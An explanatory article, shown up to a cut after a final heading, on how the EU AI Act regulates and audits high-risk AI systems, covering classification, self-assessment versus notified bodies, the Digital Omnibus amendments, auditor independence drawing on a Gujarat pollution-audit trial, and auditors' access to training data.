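# Audits of high-risk AI systems: how far they can reach into data, models and human oversight

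## What is a high-risk AI system, and what does an audit of one check?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages that end in August 2028. The Act sets stricter rules for systems whose use is riskier. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and "nudification" apps. Most AI systems face almost no requirements under the Act. High-risk AI systems fall between these two groups, and companies may sell and use them only if the systems meet a long list of requirements. They include software that helps to decide who gets a job, a loan or a visa, and software on which the safety of a medical device depends.

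An audit compares such a system with those requirements. The auditor gathers evidence about how a company built the system, how it behaves and how people use it, and judges whether that evidence meets the legal standard.

Most of the duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider is the company or public body that develops an AI system, or commissions one, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as an employer using a hiring tool. A deployer can legally become a provider if it puts its own trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies the system, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use.

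### How a system enters the high-risk class

Article 6 of the Act sets out the classification rules. A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for (Annex III) or because of the product it belongs to (Annex I). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, hosts a copy of the Act that includes the amended text (*Article 6*).

Annex III names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Each area has a short list of uses, and only those uses count as high-risk. For example, the list includes software that scores the creditworthiness of individuals, but not software that scores companies from their balance sheets. The Commission can change the list by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.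 In its first review, in May 2026, it saw no immediate need to do so, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an overview by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank.

Annex I lists EU product safety laws, including the regulations on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. Software that detects tumours in scans would normally qualify. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the category. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that serves only convenience, performance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Omnibus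 also took machinery out of the main regime and left its detailed requirements to machinery law.

In both cases, classification depends heavily on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This gives providers some influence over how their systems are classified. The European Commission tries to limit that influence in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a company presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for nearly any task, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the assistant's intended purpose. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service does not help if the company's examples or marketing promote them.

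### Two example systems

Two invented systems will make the rules easier to follow.

The hiring tool reads each applicant's CV and a short questionnaire, scores the applicant from 0 to 100 and shows the recruiter a list sorted by score. A software company, the provider, trained it on several years of applications and hiring decisions from client firms. A supermarket chain, the deployer, has bought the tool, and the chain's recruiters mostly interview people near the top of the list. The tool is high-risk because Annex III lists the recruitment and selection of people.

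Another company supplies the face-identification system, and a police force is its deployer. After a crime, officers run recorded footage from railway stations through the system. The software converts each face into a numerical template, compares it with a database of wanted persons and shows an officer the likely matches. This is remote biometric identification, a category listed in Annex III, because the system identifies people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a reference database.

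Small changes in use would move this system into another legal category. If the police ran it on live footage from the same stations, they would break a ban that has applied since February 2025, except in narrow cases such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. A border gate that only compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph performs verification, which is not high-risk. If the gate also checks the face against a criminal database, the European Commission regards it as remote identification. High-risk status does not make a use lawful, because data protection law and national police law still apply.

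### The exemption, and the human who makes the final decision

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise catch, on the ground that they do not materially influence decisions. The provider must show that the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished text.
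- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing documents before anyone assesses them.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work or their reliability.

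The hiring tool fails this test, even if its provider argues that sorting applications is merely procedural. Under the Commission's draft, software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for can count as procedural, but software that adds a score or ranking to the material for a decision generally cannot. Splitting the tool into small modules would not change this, because the Commission would assess modules that jointly shape a decision as one system.

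A company might also argue that its software is not high-risk because a recruiter decides whom to hire. The European Commission rejects this argument. A human decision-maker does not change the system's purpose, and human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so a provider cannot cite oversight to avoid that status. The human role matters only as evidence of what task the software performs, for example that it only prepares files for a person who then makes the whole assessment.

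The guidelines behind this reading are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its legal deadline. Consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has said that it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance firm Secure Privacy. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. This makes little difference to the hiring tool, because the rule on profiling is in the Act itself, and a tool that scores applicants from their personal data evaluates people in the sense that the rule describes. The guidelines matter more for borderline products, such as software that extracts qualifications from CVs without grading them.

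The provider first decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasons before selling the system, register the system in an EU database and hand over its assessment if an authority asks. Authorities can re-examine the classification later and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. An audit can therefore begin by checking whether the provider was right to think that the requirements did not apply.

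### The requirements

Articles 9 to 15 contain the requirements for the system itself:

- Article 9 requires the provider to identify, evaluate and reduce the system's risks throughout its life.
- Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data of adequate quality, including an examination for bias.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance.
- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that others can trace how it worked.
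- Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers the information they need to interpret the output and use the system properly.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use.
- Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Article 17 also requires the company as a whole to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products.

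For the hiring tool, an auditor would turn these sentences into concrete questions. Do the past applications in the training data resemble the people who apply to supermarkets? Did the provider check whether men and women score differently, and what did it do about any differences it found? Could the supermarket chain reconstruct, a year later, why an applicant ranked 212th? Does a recruiter have the time and the information to disagree with the ranking? For the face-identification system, the auditor would look first at error rates, because a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. The auditor would want those rates for different groups of people and for footage as poor as a real station camera produces.

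The Act sets no pass marks. Article 15, for example, requires "appropriate" accuracy but gives no percentage. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill this gap. These are European technical standards, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025, but they missed both that deadline and an extension to August 2025. The first standard, on quality management systems, appeared only in October 2026, and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated. An auditor examining the hiring tool today would have the legal text but very little agreement on which tests to run or what result is good enough.

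### Three activities that people call audits

Before a high-risk system goes on sale or is first used, a conformity assessment checks whether it meets the requirements. The provider carries out the assessment itself or, for certain systems, goes to a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated to assess them. A provider that cannot show that its system meets the requirements may not sell it.

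Supervision starts once the system is on the market, and national market surveillance authorities do most of it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, instead supervises certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. These authorities have powers that a notified body lacks, such as fining a company. They can also examine how a deployer uses the system in practice, which nobody can observe before sale.

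Researchers, journalists and commercial auditing firms also test AI systems, sometimes at a company's request or without its knowledge. A researcher might send the hiring tool pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name and compare the scores. Such a test can expose discrimination, but it is not a conformity assessment, and the researcher cannot order a company to open its files. The result can still reach an authority through a complaint. The AI Office may also appoint outside experts and auditors to help it monitor the systems it supervises.

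People who argue about whether audits work are often talking about different kinds of audit. A successful study by outside researchers is weak evidence about what a provider will find when it assesses its own product, and a certificate issued before the sale is weak evidence about how recruiters will use the tool two years later.

### What applies now

Under the original Act, the Annex III duties were to start on 2 August 2026 and the Annex I duties on 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed both dates because, according to its recitals, standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. The table's dates follow the amended provision in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113*.

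| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Most bans, including the one on live face identification by police | 2 February 2025 |
| Designation of notified bodies, national governance, most penalties | 2 August 2025 |
| Conformity assessment procedures, registration, market surveillance | 2 August 2026 |
| Classification, Articles 9 to 15, and provider and deployer duties for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
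| The same rules for Annex I systems | 2 August 2028 |

The assessment procedures and the authorities' powers already apply, but the requirements that an assessor would check a high-risk system against do not. Enforcement since August 2026 covers the bans, transparency, AI literacy and general-purpose models, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. An authority could act today against a police force that used live face identification unlawfully, but it could not yet fault the hiring tool under Article 10 for poor training data. Data protection and discrimination law do already bind the companies involved. In mid-2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found that several states had yet to appoint authorities.

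So nobody has yet audited a high-risk system against these duties as binding law, though a provider can rehearse the assessment voluntarily. Because there are no enforcement cases to learn from, evidence about how well such audits work has to come from experiments and audits under other laws.

Some systems will also stay outside the rules after the starting dates. A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date may keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, although vendors update such software often and a significant design change would end the exemption. The rule for public authorities is stricter. The police force and its supplier must bring the face-identification system into compliance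 by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes it.

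## Who carries out the audit, and when is it the company itself?

For most Annex III systems, the company that built the system carries out the conformity assessment itself, and nobody outside the company has to see the result before the first sale. Outside assessors help assess some biometric systems and many regulated products. Article 43 of the AI Act determines which kind of assessment a system needs, and the Digital Omnibus rewrote the article's paragraph on products in July 2026.

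| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Hiring tool, or any other system in areas 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric system in Annex III whose provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider, or an outside assessor if the provider prefers one |
| Any other biometric system in Annex III | A notified body, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions |
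| Product under Annex I, Section A, such as a medical device | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law |
| Product under Annex I, Section B, such as a machine | Product law decides, and Article 43 does not apply |

### Internal control: the hiring tool

Employment is the fourth area in Annex III. Under *Article 43*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, providers of systems in areas 2 to 8 must follow a procedure that "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". This includes police tools that do not use biometrics. A provider can still pay an outside firm to examine its product, but the firm's report would have no special status under the Act.

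The procedure is called internal control, and Annex VI describes it in a few lines. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the text, sets out the provider's checks:

- The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
- It examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15.
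- It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its monitoring of the system after sale, match the technical documentation.

The software company behind the hiring tool would start with its own procedures. Article 17 requires, among other things, written procedures for managing data and reporting serious incidents, so someone in the company checks that these exist and cover what they should. The company then reads its technical file and decides whether, for example, its comparison of men's and women's scores satisfies Article 10. It also compares the file with what its engineers did. If the file states that they removed postcodes before training, the training code should show this. When the company is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE marking (the sign that a product meets EU requirements) and registers the tool in the EU database.

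The supermarket chain's recruiters can start using the ranking before any outsider has reviewed any of this. If the company found that women score four points lower than men with similar experience and decided that the gap was tolerable, its own staff would have measured the gap, chosen the threshold and approved the product. Annex VI does not require different people to do these tasks, or any tests beyond those already in the file.

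Internal control is also a one-time assessment. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that Annex VI has no equivalent of the repeat audits that a notified body carries out. The provider must keep monitoring the tool after sale, but no assessor has to return to check this.

### Assessment by a notified body

Annex VII contains the outside alternative. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, it works like this:

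1. The provider applies to a notified body and submits the documentation of its quality management system and of each AI system that the application covers. It also declares that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which makes it harder to approach several and keep the most lenient.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system against Article 17 and gives reasons for its decision.
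3. It examines the technical documentation. It can ask for more evidence or more tests, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run suitable tests itself. Under certain conditions it can also examine the data and the model.
4. It issues a certificate or refuses one, with detailed reasons. If the training data fall short of the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before it applies again.
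5. After certification, it audits the provider periodically to see whether the company still follows its approved procedures, and it may test the system again.

Audits of the company matter because a test of the product can go out of date. A system that continues to learn may get worse, and if nobody can fully predict how a model behaves, a one-time inspection will miss some of its failures. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that an assessor must also repeatedly examine how the company notices and handles such changes. By that measure, they find that Annex VII largely works as a procedure, but they object that it applies to so few systems.

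### How standards decide who assesses a biometric system

Once the Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, any provider that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers and does not have to prove this separately. An authority can still find that the system breaks the law, but it would need evidence to overturn the presumption. Following a standard is voluntary, so the hiring tool's provider could use other methods, explain in its file why they are adequate, and still assess itself.

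For biometric systems, standards also determine whether the provider needs an outside assessor. A provider that has applied harmonised standards may choose between internal control and Annex VII. Common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission itself can adopt when standards are lacking, have the same effect. Under Article 43(1), the provider loses the choice and must follow Annex VII in these situations:

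- Neither harmonised standards nor common specifications exist.
- The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Official Journal lists a standard with a restriction. The outside assessment then covers only the restricted part.

This makes sense because a detailed standard gives a company that checks itself something definite to check against. Without one, the company would have to decide both what "appropriate" accuracy means and whether it had achieved it. But the Act allows the hiring tool's provider to decide both, even if no standard exists.

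The face-identification system would need an outside assessment if the duties applied today. The only standard to appear so far, EN 18286, deals with quality management under Article 17. It does not cover the requirements for the system itself, such as data, accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 43(1), the choice between self-assessment and outside assessment depends on standards for those requirements.

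Because the customer is a police force, the provider could not pick a commercial notified body. The market surveillance authority responsible for police systems would act as the notified body instead. This removes the commercial relationship between assessor and provider, but the authority would later have to supervise a system it had approved itself, and finding a serious fault might mean admitting that it had missed one.

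The situation could change before the duties start in December 2027. If the missing standards arrive and the provider applies all of them, it may choose internal control, even for a system that the police will use to identify suspects. The special rule for police customers only determines who the notified body is when Annex VII applies. A police force could therefore buy a face-identification system that no outsider had assessed.

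The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for any third-party assessment required for the systems it supervises. According to the amended text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and can withdraw the task at once if a body does it badly. The provider pays the notified body directly. This arrangement will apply to few systems, mainly biometric ones, because most Annex III systems need no third-party assessment and national authorities generally still supervise AI in regulated products.

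### Products that already have a safety law

The difference between the two sections of Annex I now matters more than it did. Section A lists product laws that share the AI Act's basic structure, including those on medical devices, toys and lifts. Section B lists laws for areas such as vehicles and aviation, which have their own approval systems.

For a Section A product, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. The maker of software that detects tumours in scans, for example, normally needs a notified body anyway under the Medical Devices Regulation. The same body can assess the software both as a medical device and as a high-risk AI system, provided it has the power to assess AI. A system that falls under both Section A and Annex III also follows the procedure in the product's own law.

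Product law therefore determines both the assessment procedure and whether the AI is high-risk at all, because Article 6(1) applies only where product law requires a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues reviewed every assessment procedure in the Section A laws and found that custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment, even when a failure could kill the patient, unless they are implants in the highest risk class. AI in the other custom-made devices is therefore exempt from all the high-risk requirements, which the researchers think lawmakers probably did not intend. The Omnibus did not close this gap.

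The final law closed another gap. Under the original Article 43(3), an assessor of a Section A product had to examine the AI system's documentation, but had to examine the provider's quality management system only if the product law required it. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have added the quality management system but removed the rules on examining and testing the AI system itself. Jacobs and colleagues, who finished their article before the final law, warned that this would only reverse the weakness. The adopted text requires both checks, as well as periodic audits.

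#### When a manufacturer may do without an outsider

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. A toy maker, for example, can assess its own toy if it has applied the standards for toys. Recital 20 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, states that adding high-risk AI to a product does not remove this option, as companies had feared it would. The new Article 43(3) confirms that manufacturers need not choose a third-party assessment only because their product contains high-risk AI.

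The manufacturer can use this option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI system. Until these exist, a toy maker with a high-risk AI component cannot use the option, even under the new wording.

The amendment also helps clarify which AI the classification rule treats as high-risk. Read literally, the rule would never cover AI in a product whose law lets standards replace the outside assessor, because such a law does not "require" a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues rejected this reading because it would leave the condition about AI standards without a purpose. Recital 20 supports their view, since it refers to products that contain high-risk AI and still use the standards route.

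#### Machinery

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, which takes it out of Article 43. The Machinery Regulation still requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and change their own behaviour, but the assessor works under machinery law. This may apply to a vision system that has learned to stop a robot arm when a worker comes close. Jacobs and colleagues' map still has machinery in Section A, so it is out of date on this point.

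More changes of this kind may follow. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where Section A laws that protect people at least as well can apply instead of the AI Act's requirements. The assessor of a medical device might then check some points only against medical device law.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment if it substantially modifies the system. Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or changes its intended purpose. The duty applies whether the provider plans to sell the changed version to new customers or only the current deployer keeps using it.

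Systems that continue to learn would be impossible to sell if every adjustment required a new assessment, so the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation at the first assessment. The hiring tool's provider might write that the tool will learn continuously from new applications, that its inputs will stay the same, and that it will revert to an earlier version if the gap between men's and women's scores exceeds a stated limit. Changes within that plan would need no new assessment. Extending the tool to rank existing employees for promotion, however, would change its intended purpose and require a new assessment.

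Many changes are less clear. The provider might replace its scoring model with a large language model that reads the same CVs and produces the same kind of score. The purpose would stay the same, but the new model could make different mistakes, and the old test results would be little evidence of how well it works. An unplanned change of this size would probably affect compliance.

Under internal control, the provider decides whether a change to its system is big enough to require a new assessment, which it also carries out. A provider with a certificate under Annex VII must instead tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the notified body decides whether to start a new assessment or approve the change in a supplement to the certificate. For software that changes every few weeks, this may be the biggest practical difference between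 the two procedures.

### Are notified bodies independent and able?

Article 31 sets the conditions for becoming a notified body. The body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its managers and assessors may help to design, develop, market or use such systems, and it may not sell consultancy that conflicts with its independence. It must always have enough staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI, data and legal requirements, and enough in-house expertise to judge its subcontractors' work. It also needs liability insurance and confidentiality rules. *Recital 126*, a copy of the Act's explanatory text published by the German data protection firm DATUREX, adds that the body needs suitable cybersecurity.

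These rules stop a notified body from assessing a product it helped build, but the provider still chooses the notified body and pays its fee, which is the normal arrangement under Annex VII. A notified body that fails too many products could lose customers to a more lenient one. The declaration about other applications limits this kind of shopping around.

The formal arrangements for ensuring competence look solid. An assessor usually shows its competence through accreditation, in which a national public body checks it against international standards. The European network of accreditation bodies recommends that assessors under Annex VII meet the standard for product certifiers, since they have to judge the system as well as the company's procedures. Jacobs and colleagues consider the requirements for assessors suitable almost everywhere. They work for Germany's accreditation body, so they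 can be expected to think well of accreditation, but they criticise the Act sharply on other points.

The Omnibus also made each designation more specific. A new Annex XIV lists codes for types of AI system and for the technology inside them, and a notified body may assess only the types in its designation. An assessor of a private company's face-identification system would need the code for remote biometric identification. Machine learning on images and video has a separate code.

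#### Too few authorities to appoint them

Before a state can designate a notified body, it needs a notifying authority, the public office that examines and monitors such bodies. EU states had to appoint one by 2 August 2025, along with a market surveillance authority. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview of national authorities, only nine of the 27 states, including Cyprus, Malta and Lithuania, had appointed both by 17 June 2026. The other 18, including France, Germany, Spain and Poland, had at most proposed a notifying authority, so they could not yet designate notified bodies.

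Germany's implementing law has since passed the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, a press release from the association of Germany's testing companies. The plan is to concentrate market surveillance of AI at an existing regulator, the Federal Network Agency. The association, whose members would gain business from more outside assessments, welcomed this and called for effective market supervision to be built up quickly. In Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*, notified bodies for medical devices also complained that some EU states were late. They have a commercial interest too, but the Future of Life Institute's count supports the complaint.

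The Omnibus lets a body seek designation under both the AI Act and a Section A product law through one application and one examination, if the product law provides for this. Designation under the AI Act then holds for all the Section A laws under which the body is designated. The original Act already let notified bodies for Section A products assess high-risk AI in those products, if a national authority had checked them against several of the conditions in Article 31. The Omnibus made this power temporary, and these bodies must now apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

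Recital 18 describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which takes it to late January 2028. The high-risk duties for these products start about six months later, on 2 August 2028. The power will therefore help companies that want an early assessment, but a notified body will probably need full designation by the time the duties apply. Article 43(3) gives only the deadline for applying, so it is unclear whether a body that applied on time may continue to work while it waits. A state that appoints its notifying authority in 2027 would have little time to examine the applications.

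The Commission may also be short of people. In July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's unit for evaluating the most advanced AI models had 36 staff. That unit does not assess hiring tools, so the figure is only a rough indication of staffing. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure.

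### A trial of auditors who depend on their clients

No one can yet measure how honestly notified bodies will assess AI, but pollution control provides good evidence of what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

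Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements.

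The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half continued under the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
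- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and many of the false readings lay just under it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance. In response, the factories cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely pollution varied between factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, and they had the most reason to, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

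Audit firms reported more truthfully when the factory neither chose nor paid them and someone might repeat their measurements. Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself, the improvement remained, so the new system did not improve reporting merely by attracting more honest auditors.

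#### How far it carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other sectors or countries, and the 29% figure is not a forecast for European notified bodies. These bodies may have more to lose, since an AI scandal could damage a large business in testing other products. The trial also introduced all its changes together, so it does not show whether random assignment alone or repeat measurements alone would have worked.

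AI audits also differ in how much can be measured. A second team could put an instrument in the same chimney ten days later and compare the reading with the legal limit. Parts of an AI audit can be checked in a similar way. For example, another laboratory could run the face-identification system on the same test images and see whether it gets the same error rates. But no instrument measures whether a provider's risk management is adequate, and the Act sets no numerical limits, so a lenient auditor could approve weak risk management without lying.

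The incentive, however, is the same, and Gujarat's written safeguards were similar enough to those in Article 31 to cast doubt on whether such rules are enough. Under Annex VII the provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, and the Act does not require a second team to repeat a set share of assessments. The AI Office's route is somewhat closer to the Gujarat reform, because the Commission assigns the work to the notified body and can take it away. The police route goes further, since a public authority does the assessment. Most other biometric systems that need an outside assessor will have neither protection.

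The trial did not cover companies that assess themselves, so it hardly supports leaving out outside auditors. It suggests that lawmakers who want honest outside audits also have to decide who selects the auditors, who pays them and who checks their work.

### Should providers assess themselves?

Recital 125 of the Act justifies internal control on the grounds that professional certifiers have most of their experience in product safety, while Annex III systems pose different risks. The Act therefore limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". A testing company skilled at judging pressure vessels, for example, may know little about how a CV scorer disadvantages older applicants.

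Cost and speed also favour self-assessment. An outside assessment adds a fee and a delay, which could be long because so few authorities are ready to designate assessors. The makers of hiring tools, credit scores and school software would all compete for the same few specialists, and many would need them again after each substantial modification. A small company might lose a year of sales while its finished product waited to be assessed.

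The provider's engineers also know where the data came from, which earlier versions failed and which results surprised them, while an outsider starts from documents that those engineers wrote. A provider that approves a bad product takes a legal risk, because authorities can fine it later and, as Jacobs and colleagues note, a CE marking does not protect it from product liability claims.

That last argument works best where people notice the harm. Passengers know when a lift fails, but an applicant whom the hiring tool ranks 212th receives a polite rejection, as most applicants do, and cannot see that a fairer tool would have ranked them 15th. The tool's provider is therefore less likely to face a claim, so the threat of one gives it less reason to look hard for faults. It also has an immediate reason not to find any, because each serious fault delays the launch. The engineers' knowledge is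 valuable, but an outside assessor could draw on it by questioning them.

The shortage of qualified assessors is currently a strong reason not to send every Annex III system to a notified body, but that reason will weaken as states designate more of these bodies. Article 43(6) of the Act lets the Commission extend all or part of the Annex VII procedure to the other Annex III areas by delegated act, without a new law. The Commission must take into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

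The Commission will need evidence to judge how well internal control works. Providers' own assessments cannot supply it, since each ends with the provider declaring that its system complies. Market surveillance authorities could produce some of this evidence by choosing self-assessed systems at random and repeating the tests, much as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. If the sample included the hiring tool, an authority would check the provider's figures for men and women against an independent measurement for the first time. In June 2026, most EU states had not fully settled who would carry out such a check.

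## How far can an auditor go into the training data?

An authority that wanted to repeat the hiring tool's comparison of men and women would need the provider's data, which the AI Act gives it a right to see. Notified bodies have an almost identical right. Both rights cover training data, from which the model learns; validation data, which developers use to tune the model and choose between versions; and testing data, which they hold back to measure how well the finished system works.

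Point 4.3 of Annex VII to the EU AI Act gives a notified body "full access to the training, validation, and testing data sets used", but only "where relevant" and only to the extent its tasks require. Where appropriate, and with security safeguards, the provider can grant access remotely, for example through an application programming interface (API), which lets the auditor's software query data on the provider's machines. Article 74(12) gives market surveillance authorities the same access to the data sets, with the same limits, and also gives them access to the documentation.

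Only the authority's right applies to the hiring tool, because no notified body checks the tool before it is sold. For the face-identification system, the authority that supervises police biometrics also acts as the notified body when the customer is a police force, so it could examine the data before the sale and again afterwards. Article 74(8) requires this authority to be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions. Assessors of tumour-detection software also have the right to examine training data, since Article 43(3) applies point 4.3 to products under Section A of Annex I.

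According to the amended text published by the Future of Life Institute, the AI Office may send a provider a simple request for information, which the provider is free to refuse, or adopt a formal decision. Under a decision, the provider can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and it can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice.

### What "full" and "necessary" leave open

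The Act defines neither word. "Full" most naturally means that the auditor may look at any record, and so may draw its own sample instead of accepting one the provider selected. It does not clearly entitle the auditor to take a copy away. An API that returns only totals, such as the number of women in the training data, would hardly be full access, because the auditor could not read a CV and judge whether its label makes sense. Both provisions mention remote tools as one form of full access, which suggests that a provider cannot use a limited tool to narrow the right. No court has yet ruled on this.

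It is also unclear how far back the right goes. Suppose that, before training began, the hiring tool's provider removed every applicant with a career break of more than two years. Nothing in the finished training set would reveal that most of the people removed were women. To discover this, an auditor would need the raw records or the code that cleaned them. The provider could argue that it never "used" the discarded records, since the model did not learn from them. Article 74(12) is slightly more helpful to the auditor because it covers data sets used "for the development" of the system. A notified body could also ask for the raw records as further evidence under point 4.4 of Annex VII.

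Neither provision contains a procedure for settling disagreements about what is "necessary", and a provider might insist that its documentation already answers the auditor's question. But the auditor does not have to try the documents first. The Act requires a notified body to exhaust all other reasonable means before asking for the model's parameters, but sets no such condition for data. A notified body that cannot see what it needs can also refuse the certificate. The necessity requirement probably does exclude searches unrelated to the high-risk requirements, such as a check on whether the provider paid copyright holders. Whether a provider can withhold data as a trade secret is a separate dispute.

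### What Article 10 makes auditable

Article 10 requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It also requires the provider to manage collection and labelling properly, identify gaps and examine the data for bias. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe much of this, but the description can be wrong or incomplete.

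| Subject | What the documentation can show | What only the data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Where the provider got the records, and why someone first collected them | Whether the records match that account |
| Labelling | The instructions that labellers followed, and how often they agreed | Whether the labels are right, once the auditor has relabelled a sample |
| Gaps | The shortcomings that the provider found, and what it did about them | Shortcomings that the provider missed or did not mention |
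| Representativeness | How many people come from each group | Whether the counts are correct, and whether these people resemble those the system will meet |
| Bias | The provider's tests and their results | Whether the same tests give the same results again, and whether other tests find more |

For example, each record in the hiring tool's training data is a past application, labelled with whether the client firm hired the person. The documentation can describe this accurately, but an auditor needs the applications themselves to see whether the firms turned down women whose experience matched that of the men they hired. If they did, the labels correctly record who was hired but are a poor guide to who was suitable, and the tool will learn the firms' preference for men.

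An auditor could complete much of a data audit without opening a data record. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act into two kinds of concrete checks: controls, which examine procedures and records, and tests, which measure something. Eight of its nine checks on privacy and data governance are controls, such as confirming that the provider logs changes to its data. The only test is whether the provider encrypts the data. The search for under-represented groups is also a test, but it is listed under fairness. An auditor who worked through only the data-governance checks could find that the provider manages its data carefully and miss that the data include hardly any older applicants.

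It is also disputable whether Article 10 covers a system's results as well as its data. *It's complicated* (2025), a legal analysis of the Act's fairness rules, interprets the duties to detect and correct bias as applying to input data. It contrasts them with Article 15(4), which deals with biased outputs in systems that keep learning after sale. On this reading, the provider of a hiring tool that no longer learns might satisfy Article 10 with well-balanced data even if the finished tool scored women lower. The auditor would then have to object under another provision, probably the risk-management duty in Article 9.

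### One hundred people in a test set of 5,000

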